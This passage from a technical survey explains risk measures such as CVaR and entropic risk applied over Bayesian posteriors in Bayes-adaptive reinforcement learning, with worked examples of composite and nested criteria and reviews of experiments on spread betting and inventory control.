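# Risk measures over Bayesian posteriors in Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning

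## Background: unknown environments, beliefs and risk measures

Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must act well in an environment they do not fully know, and that represent their uncertainty as a probability distribution. The agent starts with a prior over the ways the environment might behave, updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and plans using the whole distribution. In the standard theory, the best plan has the highest expected reward under this distribution. Risk-averse versions replace the expectation with a risk measure, such as the mean of the worst tenth of cases, which gives bad possibilities more weight than their probability alone would.

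An average can hide important outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi service. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest expected journey time, but bad traffic and a run of red lights occasionally make the trip extremely long. A company that loses customers over those trips may well prefer a route that is slower on average but more predictable.

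### Decisions in a known environment

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with some probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it may look at the current state alone or at the whole history. One run of the process yields a return,

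$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $H$ is the horizon and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Even under a fixed policy $G$ is a random quantity, because the transitions are random.

If the agent knows $p$, the standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards, setting the value of each state to the highest sum of immediate reward and expected (discounted) next-state value that any available action gives. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute much of the computational tractability of ordinary MDPs to this recursion. Most risk measures, unlike expectations, do not fit the recursion, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

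### Beliefs about an unknown environment

Now suppose the agent does not know the transition probabilities. Write $\theta$ for one candidate set of them, a model, and $\mu(\theta)$ for the probability the agent gives that model. After seeing a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the agent multiplies each model's probability by how well the model predicted what happened, and rescales so that the total is one:

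$$\mu'(\theta) \propto \mu(\theta)\, p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

When there are finitely many states, the agent can conveniently store such a belief as a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. This is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and its parameters act as counts, one per possible next state. After each transition, the agent adds one to the count for the state it reached. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this update rule as a step towards building a Bayes-adaptive model.

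When a delivery robot at the foot of a ramp drives forward, it can reach the top, stay where it is, or slip. With prior counts (1, 1, 1), the expected probability of each result is 1/3. In ten tries, the robot reaches the top six times, stays put three times and slips once. The counts become (7, 4, 2), and the expected probabilities become 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13, or about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. The belief also narrows: the standard deviation of the slip probability falls from 0.24 to 0.10. A hundred tries in the same proportions, starting from the same prior, would reduce it to 0.03. A risk measure over the posterior uses this spread, which is lost if the agent keeps only the mean estimate.

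### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Since the belief changes predictably with each observation, the agent can plan for its own learning by treating the belief as part of the state. The pair $(s, \mu)$ is then a state of a larger decision process, the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). Duff (2002) developed the BAMDP in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis on computing such plans. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the idea back to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and call the pair a "hyperstate".

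Nothing about the larger process is unknown. From $(s, \mu)$, action $a$ leads to $s'$ with the posterior mean probability $\bar p_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \int p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(\theta)\, d\theta$, and the new belief $\mu'$ then follows from Bayes' rule. For the robot with counts (7, 4, 2), driving forward leads to "slipped, with counts (7, 4, 3)" with probability 2/13. The ordinary recursion applies:

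$$V(s,\mu) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p_\mu(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', \mu') \Big].$$

Some authors, including Rigter and colleagues, augment the state with the history of observations rather than with the belief. This is equivalent because the prior and the history together determine the posterior.

A policy that solves the recursion is Bayes-optimal, and it accounts for the value of information without an added exploration bonus. For example, suppose an operator chooses between two machines each day. The old one always yields 0.6 units. The new one yields 1 unit on a good day and nothing on a bad day, and the operator believes the probability of a good day is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The new machine's expected yield is therefore 0.5 units, so with one day left the operator should run the old one.

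With two days left, trying the new machine first becomes the better choice. If the first day is good, the probability of the better model rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new machine's expected yield on the second day becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the first day is bad, the operator goes back to the old machine and its 0.6. The expected total yield is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21 units, against 1.20 for never trying the new machine. The information from the trial adds value only by improving later decisions. Over ten days, even the crude plan of one trial followed by nine days on whichever machine then looks better has an expected yield of 6.89 units, against 6 for never trying.

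An operator who has to learn the right model still does worse on average than one who knew it from the start, who would expect 7.5 units over the ten days. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a Bayes-optimal policy typically does worse early in learning than the best policy for the known environment, because it first has to explore.

By contrast, an agent that plans each day as if its mean estimate were the truth compares 0.5 for the new machine with 0.6 for the old one and runs the old one. It learns nothing about the new machine, so it repeats the choice forever. Duff and Barto discuss this heuristic. Cozzolino and colleagues suggested it in 1965 and noted that it may never try a very good policy that looks bad at the outset.

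The number of hyperstates in the full BAMDP grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as Duff stresses. With two actions and three possible results at each step, ten steps already allow about 60 million histories. Exact solutions are therefore limited to small problems, and adding a risk measure does not make them any easier to find.

### Value-at-risk, CVaR and entropic risk

A risk measure $\rho$ turns a random quantity $Z$ into a single number. Here $Z$ is a reward or a return, so larger is better, and $\alpha$ always means the fraction of bad outcomes that the measure looks at. The value-at-risk (VaR) at tail fraction $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the quantiles below it:

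$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_q(Z)\, dq.$$

In words, CVaR is the mean of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. The entropic risk measure works differently. It has no cut-off, and weights every outcome exponentially according to how bad it is, with a parameter $\beta > 0$ that sets the degree of aversion:

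$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log E\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big].$$

A small $\beta$ gives nearly the mean, and a large $\beta$ gives nearly the worst case. Föllmer and Schied (2008) note in *Convex and coherent risk measures* that, for a normally distributed $Z$, CVaR is the mean adjusted by a multiple of the standard deviation, and entropic risk is the mean adjusted by a multiple of the variance.

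Suppose the return is 10 with probability 0.7, 4 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.1. The worst fifth of the distribution contains all of the probability of −10 and half of the probability of 4, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 4) / 0.2 = −3. The table gives the other measures and shows the results when the worst outcome is −100 instead.

| Measure | Worst outcome −10 | Worst outcome −100 |
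|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | −2.2 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −3 | −48 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 4.1 | −77.0 |

VaR does not change, because it depends only on where the tail begins. The popular shortcut of taking the mean of all outcomes at or below the VaR would give −0.67 here instead of −3, because it counts the full probability of the outcome 4. This shortcut is safe only for continuous distributions. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* points out that models built on scenarios and finite samples produce discrete ones. A posterior over a handful of models is also discrete.

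Two other ways of writing CVaR do most of the work in algorithms. The first uses a threshold $u$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_u \Big\{ u - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[(u - Z)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. In the example the best threshold is $u = 4$, which is the VaR, and the formula gives 4 − 5 × (0.1 × 14) = −3. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, built their method of portfolio choice on finding VaR and optimising CVaR together in this way. The attraction is that once $u$ is fixed, only an expectation remains, and expectations are easy to handle.

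The other form reweights the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\xi E[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\; E[\xi] = 1.$$

We can picture an opponent who tries to lower the expectation and may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is 5. The opponent raises the probability of −10 from 0.1 to 0.5 and gives the remaining 0.5 to the outcome 4, so the expectation is again −3. When the random quantity is a value that depends on the unknown model, the opponent changes the probabilities that the agent assigns to the models. An operator who gives the bad machine model a probability of 0.1 and uses $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore evaluates the new machine as though that model were certain.

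### Properties of risk measures

Later arguments turn on a few properties, stated here for rewards:

- Monotonicity: if $Z$ is at least as good as $Y$ in every case, then $\rho(Z) \ge \rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount $c$ to $Z$ adds exactly $c$ to $\rho(Z)$.
- Coherence: $\rho$ has both properties above, scales with its argument ($\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$), and never penalises pooling ($\rho(Z + Y) \ge \rho(Z) + \rho(Y)$).
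- Law invariance: $\rho(Z)$ depends only on the probability distribution of $Z$.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) introduced the term "coherent". CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because the VaR of two combined bets can be worse than the sum of their separate VaRs. Take two independent bets that each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pay nothing. At $\alpha = 0.05$ each has a VaR of 0, but the chance of at least one loss is 0.078, so together they have a VaR of −100. Entropic risk is not coherent because it does not scale in proportion to returns. Doubling every return in the first column of the table moves its value from 4.1 to 0.8, so anyone who uses it has to choose $\beta$ with the units of reward in mind.

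*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) states the representation result that every coherent measure is the lowest expectation over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution the opponent above could produce. Under these measures, being cautious about outcomes is therefore mathematically equivalent to distrusting one's own probabilities.

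Papers define $\alpha$ differently, and confusing the definitions can reverse a conclusion. All values below are tail fractions, so CVaR at $\alpha = 1$ is the plain mean. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, work with costs and use $\alpha$ as a confidence level, so their CVaR is the mean of the worst $1 - \alpha$ share, and $\alpha = 1$ is the worst case. Their setting of $\alpha = 0.4$ is a tail fraction of 0.6, which is fairly mild. Benyamine and colleagues also use a confidence level for VaR.

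### Two sources of uncertainty

The return of a policy in an unknown environment is uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is true, and data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the model. In the taxi example of Rigter and colleagues, the day's traffic conditions are epistemic, because the system learns which roads are busy as it drives, while traffic lights and pedestrian crossings go on causing random delays however much it learns. The law of total variance splits the two exactly:

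$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{E_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(E[G \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose the operator commits to the new machine for ten days. Day-to-day luck gives the total an aleatoric variance of 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 under either model. The expected total is 9 units under one model and 1 under the other, so if the two are equally likely, uncertainty about which is right adds an epistemic variance of 16. That is about 95 per cent of the total variance, against 64 per cent for a single day. The share grows because daily luck partly cancels out over a long run, while the error from a wrong model accumulates. If the operator first sees one good day, the epistemic variance for the next ten days falls from 16 to 5.76, and the aleatoric variance stays at 0.9. A risk measure can reflect both terms or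 the epistemic one alone, depending on where in the calculation the agent applies it.

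## Where the risk measure is placed, and what changes

Given a posterior, the return of a policy is random in two layers: an epistemic one across models $\theta$ and an aleatoric one within each model. The agent can average over a layer, apply a risk measure to it, or merge the two layers first. For a fixed policy with return $G$, this gives five criteria:

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{mean}} &= E_\mu\big[E[G\mid\theta]\big] \\
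J_{\text{model}} &= \rho_\mu\big(E[G\mid\theta]\big) \\
J_{\text{run}} &= E_\mu\big[\rho(G\mid\theta)\big] \\
J_{\text{pool}} &= \rho(G) \\
J_{\text{both}} &= \rho_\mu\big(\rho(G\mid\theta)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\rho(G\mid\theta)$ is the risk of the return if $\theta$ is the true model. This risk varies with $\theta$, so the agent can apply a second risk measure $\rho_\mu$ to it, using the posterior probabilities. In $J_{\text{pool}}$ the return has the mixture distribution, which is what the agent would predict for a run after averaging over its models. The other four objectives are all composite if we count the expectation as the mildest risk measure, because they reduce each model to one number and then combine the numbers.

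### One pull of an arm

Suppose an arm (an option with an unknown payoff distribution) pays 1 with probability 0.8 under a good model and 0.2 under a bad one, and otherwise pays 0. The two models are equally likely, and the risk measure is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$.

- $J_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. It penalises neither uncertainty.
- $J_{\text{model}}$ starts from the expected payoffs, 0.8 and 0.2. The worst 0.75 of the posterior contains all of the bad model and half of the good one, so the value is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 0.75 = 0.4. It penalises epistemic uncertainty only.
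- $J_{\text{run}}$ takes the CVaR inside each model. Under the good model the worst 0.75 of outcomes contains 0.2 of zeros and 0.55 of ones, which gives 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.733. Under the bad model it contains only zeros. The average is 0.367, and the penalty is for aleatoric uncertainty.
- $J_{\text{pool}}$ sees an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.5. The worst 0.75 contains 0.5 of zeros and 0.25 of ones, so the value is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. Both uncertainties count, but the criterion does not tell them apart.
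- $J_{\text{both}}$ applies CVaR to the two numbers 0.733 and 0, and gets (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.733) / 0.75 = 0.244. It penalises each uncertainty separately.

Two other arms that also pay 1 with an overall probability of 0.5 make the differences clearer. One is a coin flip that the agent knows is fair. The other always pays the same amount, but the agent does not know whether that amount is 1 or 0.

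| Criterion | Odds of 0.8 or 0.2 | Known fair coin | Always 1 or always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J_{\text{mean}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $J_{\text{model}}$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| $J_{\text{run}}$ | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| $J_{\text{pool}}$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $J_{\text{both}}$ | 0.244 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

$J_{\text{pool}}$ gives the three arms the same value for a single pull, but not over a longer run, because epistemic uncertainty then makes up more of the total. If the agent commits to ten pulls, the pooled CVaR is 4.35 for the fair coin and 3.33 for the arm that always pays the same. $J_{\text{both}}$ ranks the mixed arm lowest because it evaluates each arm under a bad draw of the model followed by a bad draw of the payoff.

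The reweighting form of CVaR shows that part of this ordering is general. Under $J_{\text{model}}$ the opponent can reweight only the models, and under $J_{\text{run}}$ only the outcomes within each model. The pooled opponent can do either, so at equal $\alpha$ the pooled value never exceeds $J_{\text{model}}$ or $J_{\text{run}}$. $J_{\text{both}}$ never exceeds them either.

$J_{\text{both}}$ is not always the most cautious criterion. Suppose model A loses 100 with probability 0.2, model B loses 30 with probability 0.8, each otherwise loses nothing, and the models are equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the composite value is −40, from the worst half of model A. The pooled value is (0.1 × (−100) + 0.4 × (−30)) / 0.5 = −44. The pooled value is lower because its tail can combine a small share of A's outcomes with a large share of B's, whereas the composite value is computed from each model's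 own worst half.

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) brought the name "composite risk" into reinforcement learning in *SENTINEL*. They proved that $J_{\text{both}}$ is coherent when both of its risk measures are, and that an additive criterion, which sums an aleatoric and an epistemic term, reduces to $J_{\text{run}}$. In a numerical check on mixtures of 100 normal distributions, $J_{\text{run}}$ understated the pooled risk, clearly so for $\alpha$ of 0.5 and below, and $J_{\text{both}}$ came closer. The understatement follows from the opponent argument, but the closeness of $J_{\text{both}}$ depends on the mixtures tested, and $J_{\text{both}}$ is still a different criterion from the pooled risk.

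In the same paper, an ensemble of networks, each of which estimated a full distribution of returns, learned to drive on a simulated highway with ten cars. Agents that used the composite criterion crashed less often than those that used the additive one in the same algorithm.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Economists had already studied the two-layer structure. In the model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, a person prefers option $f$ to option $g$ exactly when

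$$E_\mu\big[\phi\big(E_\theta[u(f)]\big)\big] \ge E_\mu\big[\phi\big(E_\theta[u(g)]\big)\big].$$

The utility function $u$ represents the person's attitude to gambles with known odds. The distribution $\mu$ represents their beliefs about which odds are right, and the increasing function $\phi$ represents how much they mind not knowing which are right. A concave $\phi$ means aversion to "ambiguity", the economists' word for what is called epistemic uncertainty here. Klibanoff and colleagues regard the separation of ambiguity ($\mu$) from the attitude to it ($\phi$) as a key feature of the model.

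Applying $\phi^{-1}$ to each side turns this into a composite criterion, with expected utility inside and $\phi^{-1}(E_\mu[\phi(\cdot)])$ outside. Take $\phi(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and utilities of 1 and 0 for the two payoffs. The known coin is then worth 0.5, the arm with odds of 0.8 or 0.2 is worth 0.45, and the arm that always pays the same is worth 0.25. The value falls as more of the uncertainty comes from the model. CVaR at the same $\alpha$ in both layers instead gives the known coin and the arm that always pays the same equal values of 0.333. For a CVaR agent to be more averse to model uncertainty than to chance outcomes, it needs a smaller $\alpha$ in the outer layer than in the inner one.

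If both layers use entropic risk with the same $\beta$, the exponentials and logarithms cancel and $J_{\text{both}}$ equals $J_{\text{pool}}$. A larger $\beta$ in the outer layer adds aversion to model uncertainty. Using the mean in the inner layer and entropic risk in the outer layer gives one of the $J_{\text{model}}$ criteria that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) optimise in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

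If $\phi$ is linear, the model reduces to expected utility under the mixture, and the distinction between layers disappears. The average over models of $E[U(G)\mid\theta]$ is the expected utility of the pooled return, so a concave $U$ penalises both aleatoric and epistemic risk, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe this average as sensitive to aleatoric risk only. For example, the total from ten pulls of the arm that always pays the same is not random once the model is known, yet its average $\sqrt{G}$ is 1.58, against 2.24 for a certain total of 5. CVaR behaves differently, because the CVaR of a mixture is not the average of the CVaRs.

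Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the smooth model an axiomatic foundation. They studied the special case in which the person believes data could reveal the true probabilities. A learning agent's posterior can narrow to one model only under the same condition.

### Bayesian composite risk over many steps

The smooth model judges a single choice. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply the two-layer measure at every step of a sequential problem, and the belief changes between steps. They minimise costs. For rewards, their dynamic programming equation is

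$$V_t(s,\mu) = \max_a\; \rho_\mu\Big(\rho_\theta\big(R_t(s,a,\xi) + \gamma V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\big)\Big).$$

The random input $\xi$, such as a day's demand, determines both the next state and the next belief. To evaluate an action, the agent computes the next state and belief for every possible $\xi$, and adds the reward to the continuation value at that state and belief. For each model, it then applies the inner measure $\rho_\theta$ to these totals, using that model's probabilities for $\xi$. The outer measure $\rho_\mu$ combines the results across models. The agent starts this calculation at the last step and works backwards.

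"Composite" describes how the criterion combines models, and "nested" describes how it combines time steps. A criterion can be either, both or neither, and the equation above is both.

The static and nested criteria give different values for two pulls of the arm that wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The static composite criterion takes the CVaR of the two-pull total under each model (1.467 and 0.147), then applies the outer CVaR once, which gives 0.587. The nested criterion starts with the second pull. After a win, the good model has probability 0.8 and the second pull is worth 0.538. After a loss, the good model has probability 0.2 and the second pull is worth 0. Adding these values to the first payoff and applying both CVaRs again gives 0.376. The policy, the posterior and $\alpha$ are the same in both calculations, but the nested agent also treats a possible shift in belief toward the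 bad model as a bad outcome.

Backward calculation, which optimises later steps first, works because both measures are monotone, meaning that raising every continuation value never lowers today's value. With an infinite horizon, bounded costs and $\gamma < 1$, each application of the equation multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Ma and colleagues use this to show that the equation has exactly one solution and that applying it repeatedly converges to that solution.

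Several known models are special cases:

| Outer measure | Inner measure | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Expectation | Bayes-adaptive MDP |
| Coherent measure | Expectation | Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP) |
| Worst case | Expectation | Distributionally robust MDP |
| Coherent measure | VaR | Preference-robust MDP |
| Any, with all belief on one model | Any | Nested risk-averse MDP with known probabilities |

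In a distributionally robust MDP, the agent plans for the worst model in a set, here the models that the posterior does not rule out. This can be a poor way to use a posterior, because a Beta distribution (the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet) never rules out any probability between 0 and 1, so its worst case stays the same however much data arrives. Replacing the worst case with a VaR at a small $\alpha$ lets the agent ignore models that have become very unlikely.

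In a preference-robust MDP, the agent is uncertain about its own risk attitude. An exponentially distributed loss shows how this relates to model uncertainty. If the loss has rate $\theta$, its VaR at tail fraction $\alpha$ is $-\ln(\alpha)/\theta$. When the true rate is 1 but the model uses 0.5, the model's 10 per cent VaR is 4.6, which equals the true 1 per cent VaR. Uncertainty about the rate therefore has the same effect on VaR as uncertainty about the tail fraction.

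### Computing the composite value

The belief is the part of the state that is hard to represent. Ma and colleagues store it as the parameters of a standard distribution, such as the counts of a Beta, and build a grid of the parameter values the agent can reach. When the grid grows too large, their algorithm merges neighbouring points and adds points back where merging left too large a gap. In the betting problem below, the algorithm took 5.5 seconds with VaR outside and a mean inside, while an earlier method that divides up the belief space directly took 835 seconds.

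With CVaR in both layers, each step of the recursion has a convenient form. The algorithm draws $N$ models from the posterior and $M$ random inputs from each, and writes $Z_{ij}$ for the resulting reward plus discounted continuation value. Using the threshold formula for CVaR twice gives

$$\max_{a,\,u,\,w}\; u - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(u - w_i + \frac{1}{\beta M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(w_i - Z_{ij})^+\Big)^+,$$

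where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the outer and inner tail fractions, $u$ is the threshold across models and $w_i$ is the threshold within model $i$. Under suitable convexity conditions on costs and transitions, standard solvers handle this efficiently even at large sizes. VaR outside is harder, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every sampled model.

### What happens as data accumulate

Ma and colleagues prove that the optimal value and actions converge to those for the true model if the posterior mean approaches the true parameter, the posterior variance goes to zero, and the inner risk changes smoothly with the parameter. The outer measure has no effect in the limit, because the posterior is concentrated on one model and there is no uncertainty between models left to penalise. The inner measure still applies. An agent with CVaR in both layers therefore becomes averse only to randomness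 in outcomes, and one with a mean as its inner measure becomes risk-neutral.

When the posterior variance and the squared error of the posterior mean shrink like $1/t$, the gap in value shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ if the outer risk measure is an expectation or VaR. It shrinks like $1/t$ if the inner risk is flat to first order around the true parameter. The bound they derive for CVaR is slower, at $t^{-1/4}$, but they add that the CVaR of an error is at most $1/\alpha$ times its mean, so CVaR can match the faster rate.

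These results rely on the agent seeing $\xi$ whatever it does, just as a bettor can see the result of a match without betting on it. This condition does not hold when the agent has to pull an arm to learn about it.

### The spread-betting test

In the first test, a bettor with wealth of 80 plays eight rounds and stakes between 0 and 10 in each. The true probability of winning is 0.6, and the market maker takes 5 per cent of winnings. Before the first round the bettor sees $N$ past results. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on 100 independent data sets with an outer $\alpha$ of 0.6 and an inner $\beta$ of 0.8. The table gives the mean profit, with the variance across data sets in brackets. "CVaR, mean" stands for CVaR across models and a mean within each.

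| Method | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, mean | 10.85 (60.5) | 12.55 (47.6) | 12.78 (14.5) | 15.37 (0.96) |
| Point estimate, CVaR | 8.29 (50.1) | 10.76 (46.0) | 12.02 (13.6) | 14.36 (0.88) |
| Posterior: mean, mean | 12.33 (16.8) | 13.31 (14.2) | 15.37 (2.9) | 15.60 (0.82) |
| Posterior: VaR, mean | 12.12 (14.5) | 14.86 (11.0) | 15.44 (2.1) | 15.55 (0.64) |
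| Posterior: CVaR, mean | 11.43 (13.0) | 13.66 (10.1) | 15.26 (1.2) | 15.89 (0.63) |
| Posterior: CVaR, CVaR | 9.09 (12.4) | 11.63 (9.7) | 14.79 (1.2) | 15.39 (0.67) |
| Worst case over sampled models | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Most of the stability comes from learning during play rather than from risk aversion. With five past results, a bettor who trusts a point estimate stakes the maximum in every round if at least three were wins, and otherwise never bets. The first case has probability 0.68 and earns 16 on average before commission, which gives a mean of 10.9, almost exactly the figure in the table. The Bayesian bettor can correct a bad start during the eight rounds, which cuts the variance from 60.5 to 16.8 without any risk aversion. Adding CVaR across models reduces the variance only to 13.0 and lowers mean profit by 0.9.

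The VaR row uses a tail fraction of 0.6, which picks a model somewhat better than the median one, so the criterion is not cautious. This may explain why the VaR bettor earns more than the risk-neutral one at $N = 10$. The worst-case bettor never bets, even after 150 results, because a large enough sample of models will include some that lose money. By then, such models make up only about one per cent of a typical posterior.

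Some of the figures do not fit the stated settings. After commission, the highest possible mean profit over eight rounds is 13.6, so the reported values above 15 seem to exclude the commission. The rows with CVaR on outcomes are harder to explain. At $\beta = 0.8$, a bettor who knew the winning probability was 0.6 would value a stake of 10 at (0.4 × (−10) + 0.4 × 9.5) / 0.8 = −0.25 and decline it, but a mean profit of 14 or 15 requires betting in nearly every round. The comparison between the two risk-neutral rows is safer to rely on because it does not depend on $\beta$.

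Ma and colleagues also varied the two tail fractions and found that the inner one, $\beta$, had the stronger effect on caution. When $\beta$ is very small, the bettor considers only the outcome of losing, which is possible under every model, so no amount of favourable data makes it less cautious. If the inner risk measure is instead a mean and $\alpha$ is small, the bettor considers pessimistic winning probabilities, which rise as wins accumulate.

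### The inventory test

The second test has an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.8. A manager orders stock at 2 per unit, pays 4 for each unit left over and 6 for each unit of unmet demand, and does not know the average of the Poisson-distributed demand. If the average were known to be 10, restocking to 10 units each period would minimize expected cost. The manager starts with a Gamma(1, 1) prior over the average. If observed demand averages 10, the posterior mean is 9.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9 after ten periods, and 9.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 after a hundred.

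Across 100 simulated demand histories, the largest gap between the manager's optimal value and the true one fell towards zero, as the theory predicts. With CVaR in both layers, the gap fell more slowly but varied less between histories than with VaR outside and a mean inside. Ma and colleagues interpret the slower fall as consistent with their $t^{-1/4}$ bound. But the two versions also use different inner measures, so the test does not isolate the effect of the outer one. When the true average demand was below 10, the risk-averse versions had lower costs than the risk-neutral Bayesian one.

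## Risk aversion about the model only

The criterion $J_{\text{model}}$ takes the expected return under each model and applies a risk measure to those expected returns. It suits an agent that understands the noise in its environment better than the environment itself. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis have in mind automated driving, where systems are nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, add that only one model is true, so a belief spread over several is bound to be wrong, while the randomness within each model may be well understood.

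Whether such an agent can use new evidence depends as much on the algorithm as on the criterion, because only some algorithms produce a policy that can change when observations favour a different model.

### The exponential objective

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis maximise the entropic risk of the expected return across models:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_\mu\Big[e^{-\beta E[G\mid\theta]}\Big].$$

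In their paper a negative $\beta$ means aversion. Here the sign is reversed, so that a larger positive $\beta$ means more aversion. For small $\beta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi) \approx E[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(E[G\mid\theta]\big).$$

The paper gives this expansion for the return itself, whose variance includes both kinds of uncertainty. For the objective above, only the epistemic part of the variance remains.

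In the earlier example of the operator's ten-day commitment to the new machine, expected totals of 9 and 1 gave an epistemic variance of 16. At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation gives 4.2 and the exact value is 4.22. At $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives −3, which is below both expected totals, and the exact value is 1.69. The mean-minus-variance approximation is therefore safe only when $\beta$ is small relative to the differences between models.

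### Backward induction with one value function per model

For a finite set of models, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis propose an approximate form of dynamic programming. It keeps a separate value function $V_\theta$ for each model and repeats three updates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a) &= R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s') \\
\pi(s) &= \arg\max_a \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,U\big(Q_\theta(s,a)\big) \\
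V_\theta(s) &= Q_\theta\big(s,\pi(s)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $U(x) = -e^{-\beta x}/\beta$. The algorithm computes each action's value under each model, picks the action with the best risk-adjusted average, and records that action's value under each model. If the posterior is continuous, the agent can sample models from it.

The belief $\mu$ stays fixed and the policy depends only on the physical state, so the policy does not respond to evidence that arrives while the robot is acting. Suppose the delivery robot can slip under only one of its models. Once it has slipped, it should be certain of that model, but the policy still chooses the next action using the weights from the foot of the ramp. Because the algorithm optimises each state separately with these weights, it may also miss the best policy for the objective evaluated from the start.

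### A policy gradient for larger problems

When the states are too many to list, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis adjust the parameters of a neural-network policy in the direction that raises the objective:

$$\nabla J_\beta = \frac{E_\mu\big[e^{-\beta E[G\mid\theta]}\,\nabla E[G\mid\theta]\big]}{E_\mu\big[e^{-\beta E[G\mid\theta]}\big]}.$$

This is an average of each model's ordinary gradient, with extra weight on models under which the current policy does badly. For the ten-day commitment at $\beta = 0.1$, the bad model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

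The algorithm estimates both expectations by sampling models and simulating runs. It uses separate samples for the numerator and the denominator, so that errors in the denominator change only the average length of the step. Shared samples would correlate the errors in the two and bias the step's direction. Another bias remains because the algorithm puts simulated returns inside the exponential in place of exact expectations. Noise in the simulated returns inflates the weight of models with variable returns, which introduces some of the aversion to chance that the criterion is meant to exclude. Simulating more runs per model reduces this bias.

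The agent follows the new policy for a whole episode and then updates its posterior, so it cannot use what it learns until the next episode.

### What the first experiments found

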